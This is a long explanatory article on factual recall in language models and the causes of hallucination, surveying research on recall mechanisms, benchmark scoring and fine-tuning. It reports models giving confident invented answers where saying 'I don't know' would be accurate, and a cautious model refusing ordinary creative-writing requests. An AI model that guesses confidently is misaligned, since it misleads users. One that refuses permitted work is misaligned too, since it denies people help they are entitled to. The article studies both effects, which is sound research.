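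A model can't keep most of its training text word for word. At 3.6 bits per weight, 8 billion weights hold 3.6 gigabytes, while Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size whose training text took up about 7 terabytes.

### How a model completes one sentence

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) investigates how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, recall the facts needed to complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the right continuation is "Apple".

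Models of this kind consist of a stack of layers, 48 in the version of GPT-2 they used. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called a representation, and every layer adds to it:

new representation = old representation + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part, also called an MLP, processes each token separately.

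In the early layers, the feed-forward parts add information associated with the subject, "Beats Music", at the last token of its name. This happens before the model uses the question of ownership. Geva and colleagues checked this by converting the representation of a subject into the tokens it would make most probable. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens also occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share fell by about 88% when the researchers switched off the feed-forward parts of ten consecutive early layers, and by less than 30% when they switched off attention instead.

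To recall who owns Beats Music, the model also needs information from the words "is owned by". Attention carries this information to the final position, where the model predicts the next token. Blocking this flow in the relevant layers lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45%.

In somewhat higher layers, attention at the final position draws on the enriched representation of "Beats Music" and picks out "Apple". Blocking the flow of information from the subject at this stage lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. The right answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation, and attention moved it to the top, so the attention heads do more than copy the most prominent association. Some heads stored particular subject-answer pairs in their own weights, so the facts are not all in the feed-forward layers.

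The researchers saw attention pick out the answer in this way in 68% of the sentences they gave GPT-2. They studied only sentences the models completed correctly, so we can learn little from the experiments about what happens when recall fails. If training included little about a name, the early layers presumably add little. Researchers have looked for internal signals of this kind to detect names a model doesn't know.

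Later work has kept the general account but found that some details differ between models. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes a similar sequence as the standard account. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed the importance of the early feed-forward parts in GPT and Llama models. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, early attention contributed more. One of their tests did not show this, since disrupting the early attention layers hardly changed the result, but blocking those layers' output completely confirmed it.

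*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai et al., 2024) found that the final step of recall adds several contributions together. For a prompt such as "[a player] plays the sport of", some attention heads respond mainly to the player, while others respond mainly to the phrase about sport and do not favour that player's sport over others. If the information about the player is weak, the sum could still favour some sport, which may partly explain why wrong answers are so often of the right type.

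The division into early and late layers is also too simple. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that could process the subject's representation well enough for the model to recall a given fact. The model could do without most layers, but it needed several separate steps. For most facts, at least one other set of layers also worked.

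### Stored but not recalled

These methods require access to a model's weights, which the companies behind the leading models don't give to outsiders. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) therefore tested 13 models only by asking them questions. In the title's metaphor, an empty shelf is a fact the model hasn't stored, and a lost key is a fact it has stored but can't produce.

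They took 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to generate and filter ten questions about each. One of the facts is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

To test whether a model has encoded this fact, the researchers give it the article's text up to the words "along with bassist" and ask it to continue. They also give it the same passage followed by a question about the bassist's name. The passage doesn't contain the answer, but it closely resembles what the model probably saw in training. The researchers don't let the model think before answering, because then it might work out the answer instead of recalling it.

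The recall test removes the passage. Two differently worded questions ask for the bassist who formed Love and Money with the three musicians, and two more ask for the band that Paterson formed with them. The other four are multiple-choice versions of these.

Each model answered every question eight times. If c answers were correct and i incorrect, its grade was

g = c / (c + i)

and it passed if g was above 0.5. Partial answers and abstentions did not count. A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tests, and knows it if it passes all four recall questions.

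The results combine to give five "knowledge profiles". A model may recall an encoded fact directly, only with thinking, or not at all. If it has not encoded the fact, it may still reach the answer by thinking, perhaps through inference, or it may fail. The table gives the percentages for some of the models. It leaves out facts that a model answered directly without having encoded them, which make up at most about 1% for these models.

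| Model | Encoded | Known directly | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 72% | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 62% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 57% | 18% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 36% | 9% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43% | 10% | 4% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14% | 1% | <1% | 13% |

Calderon and colleagues report that frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without thinking. (Their detailed results give 26% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5.) Newer models have since replaced all of these. Between the smallest and the largest of Google's Gemma models, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% to 23%, while the share encoded but not recalled more than doubled, because a larger model stores more facts that it can fail to recall.

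The results also change how to interpret the older finding about rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, but it directly recalled 85% of the popular facts it had encoded and only 63% of the rare ones. In the smaller Gemma models, rarity still had a large effect on encoding. Kandpal and colleagues may have been right about the models of 2022, but in the largest current models frequency seems to affect recall more than encoding. However, page views only roughly indicate how often a fact appears in training data.

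Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to Wikipedia's wording with more conversational ones in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. Earlier research, including work by Jiang and colleagues on BERT-era models, had found that a better prompt could bring out more facts. Modern models have been trained far more on answering questions, which may explain the change. Removing the surrounding passage or reversing the question still made recall much harder.

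The 95 to 98% may not be a general measure of what models have stored. Developers probably give Wikipedia extra weight in pretraining, and other websites copy and paraphrase it. The researchers also chose facts that even small models had a good chance of having encoded. GPT-5 answered only 39% of the specialist questions on AA-Omniscience correctly. Many of its errors may well come from facts it never stored, but nobody has run the encoding test on those questions.

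The definitions also make the gap between storage and recall look wide. A fact counts as encoded after one success out of two, with generous help from the passage, but counts as known only after four out of four. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded, and passed both reverse questions as well for about 65%. Asking only the direct questions would therefore reveal about half as many recall failures.

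### The reversal curse

A language model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A, a weakness Berglund and colleagues (2024) called the "reversal curse". The model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, though to a person these seem to be the same fact.

The way models are trained makes this less surprising. Training on the sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" trains a model to predict "Boardwalk" from "Oasis", but not the reverse. In the recall process described above, the early layers learn to add the Boardwalk to the representation of Oasis, but this sentence doesn't train them to add Oasis to the representation of the Boardwalk.

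Many researchers concluded that the model never learns the link from B to A, but Calderon and colleagues conclude from tests of 13 models that models learn the link in both directions and merely fail to recall it in reverse. All but one of the models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5, for example, recalled 74% of encoded facts in the reverse direction and 83% in the direct one. When the models could choose from four options, however, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four.

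The multiple-choice test shows that the information is in the model, but not that the model has learned the link in both directions, because a model could pass using only the forward link. Given the options Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue, it can check which band name leads it to recall Bobby Paterson, which requires no link from Paterson to the band. Facts on the web also often appear in both orders, so the 9-point gap for GPT-5 doesn't show what a model learns from text in only one order. The study does show that failing a reverse question is poor evidence that a fact is missing from the model.

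### What thinking adds

Thinking mainly helps models recall facts that they have encoded but do not know directly. In models trained to think, it recovered 40 to 65% of these facts. For GPT-5, it recovered 22 of the 34 percentage points. It recovered less than 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded.

The questions don't require multi-step reasoning, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by chance. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model recall a stored fact, for example by first writing about Oasis's early days in Manchester. That text then becomes part of the context, much like the Wikipedia passage in the encoding test.

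The evidence is against the first explanation, at least for models specially trained to think, because their eight answers became more consistently correct. Inference is harder to rule out because a model that has encoded one fact about a band has probably encoded others from which it could guess the answer, so inference would also work better on encoded facts. The researchers favour recall because the questions are so simple, and recall seems the more likely explanation for most of the gain.

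Thinking helped most where recall without it was weakest. In Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall of encoded facts by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

Step-by-step reasoning does not have the same effect in every model. The Gemma models, which were not specially trained to think, became more likely to give the right answer at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to give it consistently. Thinking also makes answers slower and more expensive. The frontier models could recall between 10 and 20% of the facts only by thinking, and a model can't easily tell in advance which questions need it.

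### Can training improve recall directly?

In May 2026, Yang and colleagues tried to improve how well models recall facts without thinking first. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several answers to a question, another language model marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the better answers more probable. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on questions from existing quiz collections, and removed any test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions.

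Accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points on average, a relative gain of about 27%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 30% to 46% on Natural Questions, which contains questions people had typed into Google, and from 64% to 70% on the trivia collection TriviaQA. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers generally helped much less. The method also raised the accuracy of a model with 72 billion weights from 35% to 50% on Natural Questions.

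Since the test covered different facts from the training, the models can't simply have learned the test answers from it. Yang and colleagues argue that the training gave the models better access to facts they already had. As evidence, they drew up to 256 answers per question from the original models, and these usually included the answer that the trained models gave on the first attempt. The trained models did about as well with one or two attempts as the original models did with 16 or 32.

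They also counted how often the right answer had appeared in 128 attempts before training. When a model's usual answer was wrong but the right one had appeared 9 to 16 times, training corrected about 52% of the errors. When the right answer had never appeared, training corrected only 6 to 13%.

Surprisingly, the most useful training questions were those the original model had failed in all 128 attempts. They made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone produced about 83% of the full gain. During training the model made many more attempts and occasionally got the right answer, which the training then reinforced. The model may have learned new facts from the judge's marks on these questions, since the marks showed which guess was right, but that can't explain the improvement on the separate test facts.

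The evidence that the gain comes from better access to stored facts, rather than from new knowledge, is good but not conclusive. A model that makes 256 guesses at a year or a common surname will sometimes be right by luck, so a correct answer among them doesn't prove that the fact was stored. Part of the gain may also come from clearer answers. Yang and colleagues compared the judge with human graders on 200 answers. The judge never accepted an answer that the graders rejected, but it wrongly rejected 11% of the answers from before training and 5% of those from after. The sample is small, but if it is representative, several points of the average gain could come from easier grading.

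The method did not work on SimpleQA. Llama scored 5.4% before training and 4.7% after, and the other two models stayed below 5%. This would be expected if reinforcement learning mainly improves access to stored facts, because models of this size have probably stored few of the facts tested, and training has almost nothing to reinforce when a model is almost never right. Frontier models store far more facts, so they could gain more from better recall. But their developers already use a great deal of reinforcement learning, so their scores may already include some of that gain.

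## Why training produces confident false answers

A language model that cannot recall a fact often gives a false answer rather than "I don't know." Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Pretraining makes some false statements statistically unavoidable, and developers then judge models by tests that reward guessing. The paper, published in *Nature*, revises the 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The first reason rests on a mathematical proof about models that have only been pretrained. The second is an argument about incentives and has less evidence behind it.

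### Generating statements and judging them

Models repeat some errors from their training text, such as common misconceptions. But pretraining would produce false statements even if the text contained no errors.

A proof that pretraining leads to errors has to show that a model that predicts text well will also make errors. It is easy to describe a model that never errs, such as one that answers "I don't know" to everything or one that recites its training documents word for word. But pretraining improves a model's ability to predict new text, and both of these models do that badly.

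Kalai and colleagues compare text generation with a simpler task, which they call the "is-it-valid" problem. A program must label each statement valid or invalid. Half of the statements come from error-free training text, and the other half are plausible errors chosen at random. The program can learn spelling rules from examples and use them to reject "Greatings. How kan eye help?", but no rule separates a stranger's true birthday from the 364 false ones.

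Any language model can do this labelling, because it assigns a probability to every text. The program accepts a text if the model gives it a high enough probability and rejects it otherwise. Theorem 1 relates the program's mistakes to the errors the model generates:

err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

- V is the set of valid texts, E is the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
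- err is the probability that a text the model generates belongs to E.
- errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of the is-it-valid test that the program gets wrong if it accepts only texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|.
- δ is the gap between the share of training text above this threshold and the share of the model's own output above it. It measures one kind of miscalibration.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing how often a wrongly accepted statement appears in the test with how often the model generates it. False statements make up half of the test and are all equally likely, so each has a probability of 1/(2|E|) in the test, where |E| is the number of false statements. The program accepts a statement only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The model therefore generates each false statement the program accepts more than twice as often as it appears in the test.

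Now suppose the program rejects valid text because the model gives it a low probability. If a share b of the training text falls below the threshold, these mistakes add b/2 to errᵢᵢᵥ. About the same share of the model's output falls below the threshold, differing from b by at most δ by definition. Very little of that output can be valid, because there are only |V| valid texts and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Errors must therefore make up at least b − δ − |V|/|E| of the output. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

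A single birthday shows how tight the inequality can be. Suppose the training data never mentioned the date, so the best the model can do is to give each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the program rejects every date, including the true one, and gets half of the test wrong. Nothing lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem gives

err ≥ 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 99.7%

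and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also about 99.7%.

The theorem is informative only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps it small. If too much or too little of the model's output lay above the threshold, scaling all the probabilities above it up or down together would improve the model's predictions, and training would probably make such a simple improvement. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions are consistent with this, since the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. A model that always answers "I don't know" can avoid errors without contradicting the theorem because its δ is large, since all of its output is above the threshold and most of the training text is not.

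The theorem also covers errors on questions that do have a pattern, if the model represents the pattern badly. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to think before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Thinking could fix this error because the question contained all the information needed to answer it.

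### The singleton bound

Getting a number from the theorem requires knowing how many facts the training data missed. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this from the data. The chance that the next observation will be new is roughly the share of observations so far that occurred exactly once.

If you collect a large number of birthday statements at random and then take one out, that statement is new compared with the rest only if it occurred exactly once, meaning that no other statement in the collection is about the same person. Any statement could have been the one taken out, so the chance of drawing a new one equals, on average, the share of statements that occur once, called the singleton rate.

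Suppose a training set contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate is then 20%, and about 20% of new statements from the same sources would be about people whose birthdays are not in the training set. A calibrated pretrained model gives dates for such people about as often as the sources do. It has no information about them, so it is wrong 364 times out of 365. If people ask about each person as often as the sources mention them, the model should get about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

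The number of people mentioned once, 20 million, only indicates how many other people the data missed. A model could memorise the birthdays of all 20 million, so its errors don't have to be about those people.

The exact result, Theorem 3, includes some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, here 364. In the example, the corrections other than δ come to about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, which leaves a minimum error rate of 18% for a perfectly calibrated model. With only 10,000 examples, the last correction would be about 90 points and the bound would be useless.

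The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also describes a simple calibrated model that comes close to this minimum. It memorises every answer in the data. For other questions, it abstains as often as the sources do and otherwise picks an answer at random. In the birthday example, its error rate would be at most about 20.1%, so the lower bound cannot be raised much.

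This model also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem. In pretraining, a language model learns how often writers say they don't know somebody's birthday, but whether a writer knew the date has little to do with whether the language model can give it correctly.

Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the bound, which did not cover questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Miao and Kearns (2025) tested that version in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, using models small enough for them to control the data completely. They trained the models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. The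 rise would have been steeper for a perfectly calibrated model, but miscalibration also grew with the singleton rate, and greater miscalibration lowers the bound.

Miao and Kearns then deliberately made some models miscalibrated. They fine-tuned a small version of Google's T5 on invented biographies with a singleton rate of about 28%. Toward the end of training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times, which made the model overconfident about them. The share of false statements fell by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. In two GPT-2 models, repetition at the end made the results worse, and repetition at the start reduced false statements by only 8 to 10%. The experiments support a link between rare facts, calibration and errors, but the method isn't a dependable remedy. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it, so the paper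 is not a very independent check.

The 20% in the birthday example is not a forecast for a chatbot, because the theory simplifies a great deal:

- It describes pretrained models, while nearly everybody uses models after post-training, which can make them abstain more.
- It assumes that correct answers are random. A model can often guess somebody's nationality from their name, so its errors on such questions could be fewer.
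- It assumes that questions are distributed like the training text. A user who asks mostly about celebrities will see fewer errors, and one who asks about distant relatives will see more.
- It counts an answer as either right or wrong, so a biography with one false date is as bad as one that is false throughout.

The bound also excludes errors on facts that were in the training data. Calderon and colleagues found that even the best models of early 2026 failed to recall many facts they had stored, and those failures would add to the minimum error rate set by the bound. For facts that nearly always recur, such as the capitals of countries, the singleton rate is close to zero, so the bound sets almost no minimum. Models do rarely get capitals wrong, but they also invent books and articles, even though most real publications are mentioned many times. A later section discusses these inventions.

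### Why guessing raises a test score

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring tests discourages abstaining.

If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, a model gets the highest expected score by always guessing. On 100 questions where it is 30% sure of its answer, guessing earns 30 points and produces 70 wrong answers on average, while abstaining earns no points. Guessing still has the higher expected score when the model is only 1% sure.

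Now let a wrong answer cost L points. If c is the probability that the answer is correct, a guess is worth

c − (1 − c) × L

on average. This is positive only if c(1 + L) > L, so a model should answer only if its confidence exceeds

t = L/(1 + L)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Average score for a guess at 30% confidence | Confidence needed to answer (t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 50% |
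| 3 | −1.8 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | 90% |

The net score used earlier has a penalty of 1. At 30% confidence, guessing loses points on average if the penalty is above about 0.43. Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns none, it again makes sense to answer only when more than 75% sure.

Few influential tests penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten tests that appear on prominent leaderboards, including GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair reply that may contain factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, while a reply that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4. "I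 don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

Developers use such scores when they choose training data, methods and the version of a model to release. If they pick whatever raises accuracy, they will tend to pick models that guess, even unintentionally. The researchers argue that adding another test for hallucination would do little, because a developer who improved on it would lose points on many better-known tests.

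Search reduces the number of questions a model can't answer, but the incentive to guess remains when search fails. Human raters may strengthen that incentive. In one common form of post-training, people compare answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, so a plausible made-up answer can earn a higher reward than "I don't know".

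### Telling the model how its answers will be scored

Kalai and colleagues propose including a test's scoring rules in its questions, which they call an open rubric. A student who knows that wrong answers lose points can decide when to guess, but a language model usually isn't given this information. Developers could add the rules to existing tests, so that scoring well on well-known leaderboards would no longer conflict with caution.

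To see what difference this makes, the researchers used all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA to test a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers each question twice, then sees both answers and judges whether they agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it says "I don't know". The researchers ran the experiment in February 2026 on four models that were among the best at the time.

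Each cell in the table gives the model's score without the consistency check, followed by its score with the check.

| Model | Accuracy, no rules given | Net score, no rules given | Accuracy, rules given | Net score, rules given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
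| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

When the question did not include the rules, the check lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points but also prevented many errors. GPT-5's share of wrong answers (accuracy minus net score) fell from 44% to 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still have rejected the method.

When the question stated the scoring rules, the check improved every score in the table, and it also helped with penalties of 3 and 9. But part of this result follows from the design. When the rules set no penalty, the researchers replaced the check with one in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains, which unsurprisingly does not lower accuracy. The net score also favoured the original check when the question did not state the rules, so a penalty alone would have been enough to reward it. Stating the rules also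 makes it fair to compare accuracy, because every model is told when it should guess.

The researchers reran the earlier SimpleQA comparison between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. Without instructions, o4-mini again got more questions right, 20.6% against 16.0%, while GPT-5-mini usually abstained. When they told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, so the older model had looked more accurate only because it guessed more.

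Stating the rules also changed the models' behaviour without any check. Grok 4's net score rose from 2 to 22 when the question mentioned the scoring. But the experiment changed the prompt and did not train a model on open rubrics, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on them would also be more cautious with ordinary users, who rarely say how sure they want it to be. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without stated rules are closer to real use in this respect.

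### Fine-tuning on facts a model does not know

Another cause of false answers is supervised fine-tuning, which is usually part of post-training. In this step, a model learns to imitate good replies written by people or by other models. If a reply contains a fact the model doesn't know, the model may learn to state things it has no basis for.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea on a mid-sized version of Google's PaLM 2. They asked the pretrained model each question 170 times, varying the example questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large question sets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions.

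The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. If the researchers stopped training early, the unknown facts did little harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. With longer training, accuracy on the test questions fell roughly in a straight line as the model learned more unknown facts:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × k − 8.3 × u

Here k and u are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. In the extreme case, the researchers trained a copy only on unknown facts until it had learned them all. Its accuracy on facts the original model had reliably known was then 56%, compared with 96% when they stopped training early. The damage also spread to unrelated subjects. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

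Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented the decline. With a training set of half known and half unknown facts, the ordinary model answered every test question and got 43% right. The model trained to say "I don't know" answered 59% of the questions and got 62% of those right, or about 36% of all questions. It gave wrong answers to only about 22% of all questions, compared with 57% for the ordinary model, but still scored lower on plain accuracy, which is a small example of the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe.

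Later experiments suggest that much of the damage was ordinary forgetting, whereas Gekhman and colleagues had thought the model learned to answer without any basis in its existing knowledge. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in small Qwen and Llama models. In the main Qwen model, accuracy on facts it had already learned fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned new ones, but hardly fell when the training set contained only facts it had already learned.

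To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries a set of invented places were in. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million invented places, realistic names reduced the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points, while random codes reduced it by no more than 4. If the model were learning a general habit of guessing, the two losses should have been similar. With 10,000 places, the loss rose steadily from 2 to 10 points as the names became more like those of real cities. The new facts seem to overwrite old ones that the model represents in a similar way, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece may lead the model to place Milan there too.

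Penalizing the model for drifting from its earlier predictions cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts. This is good evidence that interference causes most of the forgetting. It is weaker evidence against a habit of guessing, because the test included only facts the model had known before. It therefore couldn't show whether the model had become more willing to answer questions about things it had never known. A model might also learn to treat codes like "Loc_fcfb46ee" as a special case and not apply the habit to real names.

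Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, come closer to testing willingness to answer. They split the replies in real conversations into individual claims and checked which ones a pretrained Qwen model with 4 billion parameters could recall. They then fine-tuned the model on these conversations, varying the share of known claims while keeping the number of refusals the same, and asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people.

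| Known claims in training | Refusals out of 500 | Claims supported by Wikipedia, among those the model made |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 52% |
| 50% | 13 | 40% |
| 0% | 4 | 39% |

The model trained only on claims it knew was far more likely to decline to answer. Forgetting alone would not easily explain this, so fine-tuning on unknown facts probably both disturbs old knowledge and makes a model more likely to answer. But raising the share of unknown claims from half to all made little difference, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found a linear relationship.

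Caution also had drawbacks. The model trained only on known claims produced 2,679 supported claims in total, compared with 4,268 for the model trained on an even mix. A similar model refused 30 of the 541 prompts in an instruction-following test. Most of the refused prompts asked for creative writing, which did not require factual accuracy.

Developers have known about this problem for some time. Gekhman and colleagues note that Meta matched the fine-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models to what the models had already learned. The effect may therefore be smaller in current commercial models than in these experiments, but the companies behind the leading models don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to check.

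### Is hallucination unavoidable?

Some researchers argue that no training method can eliminate hallucination. Ziwei Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that no language model can learn every computable function, so every model will answer some questions incorrectly.

Kalai and colleagues reply that a model doesn't have to answer. They describe a system that does arithmetic with a calculator, answers a fixed list of questions, such as what the chemical symbol for gold is, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates. Their theorem applies only to calibrated models, so it doesn't rule out this system, which is badly calibrated as a predictor of text.

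The reply is correct but proves little, because nobody would want to use a chatbot that can answer only the questions on a list. Neither the impossibility theorem nor the counterexample shows how many useful answers a model must give up to avoid a given number of false ones, which is the practical question.

Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) address this trade-off more directly by studying a model that sees examples from an unknown set of valid texts and has to generate new ones. Kalai and colleagues summarise this and related work as showing that, for broad classes of such sets, a model that goes beyond its examples must either produce some invalid texts or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. This is because the examples fit more than one possible set, so a model that covers everything in the largest of them will sometimes produce texts outside the true one.

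Abstention does not refute this result, since a model that abstains gives up some of the range of true statements it can produce. But people who ask a chatbot for facts need true answers to their own questions, so the lost range matters to them only if it affects those answers. The theorem does not establish how large the loss would be in practice. Together, these results make it unlikely that a model could answer everything and never be wrong, but they do not rule out models that are wrong much less often than today's.

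### How much do the incentives explain?

The argument about scoring has a different problem. Models from the leading laboratories vary widely in how often they guess, even though the laboratories all compete on much the same leaderboards. If scoring were the main cause of guessing, one would expect the models to guess about equally often. In the SimpleQA experiment, before the researchers mentioned any scoring rules, Gemini 3 Pro abstained on about 1% of the questions, Grok 4 on 4%, GPT-5 on 7% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 33%. Later results on AA-Omniscience differ even more, with a hallucination rate of 4% for the two Gemini 4 models and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

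These figures are still consistent with an incentive to guess. Claude Opus 4.5's caution lowered its score, since its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the researchers told it to guess, while Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 71%. Anthropic presumably thought the caution was worth the lost points, or cared less about that test. The incentive may also be changing. Artificial Analysis now publishes hallucination rates and counts them in its overall index, which gives developers a reason to reduce guessing. Google's and OpenAI's models improved during 2026, possibly in response, but customer complaints or better training methods could equally explain the improvement.

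In at least one open model, the later stages of post-training made guessing less common. Becker and colleagues tested OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion weights whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. When asked for 500 biographies, it refused 9 times after supervised fine-tuning, 200 times after training on preferred answers, and 229 times after reinforcement learning. The share of supported claims rose from 31% to 52%. If the later stages always rewarded confident answers, guessing should have become more common.

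A direct test would post-train several copies of one pretrained model, changing only the scoring rule, and compare how often the copies guess when answering ordinary users. The *Nature* paper does not do this. Its experiment shows that a developer who judged by accuracy would reject one particular method for reducing errors, but not how often developers have rejected such methods for that reason. Three of the paper's four authors were OpenAI employees when they did the work, and its argument places much of the responsibility on tests that the whole field uses. A laboratory can penalise wrong answers in its own training even if public leaderboards do not.

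The most reasonable interpretation is that models lose points for caution when they are scored on accuracy, and each laboratory decides how many points to give up. Better scoring would reduce that loss, but it would not be enough by itself, because a model also has to detect when it is likely to be wrong. When Kalai and colleagues set penalties of 3 and 9 for wrong answers and gave the models the rules, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

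## How a model can detect that it does not know and decline to answer

To decline to answer when it should, a model needs some sign that its answer is likely to be wrong. Researchers have found such signs in models' internal states, in the probabilities that models compute, and in how much the answers vary when someone repeats a question. These signs predict errors better than chance, but they miss many. They work best on names that rarely appeared in a model's training data and worst on errors the model makes every time.

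### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Geva and colleagues found that when a model processes a name, its early layers add what the model has learned about that person or thing. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for an internal sign of whether the model has anything to add. They studied Gemma 2, a family of small open Google models, with a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a model's internal representation into many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the text that activates it.

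The team asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if a model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and left out the cases in between. Then they searched for features that were active on the last token of most known names but few unknown ones, or the reverse. The best features worked for all four types of name. One responded to LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". Another responded to the made-up player Wilson Brown, *20 Angry Men*, "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

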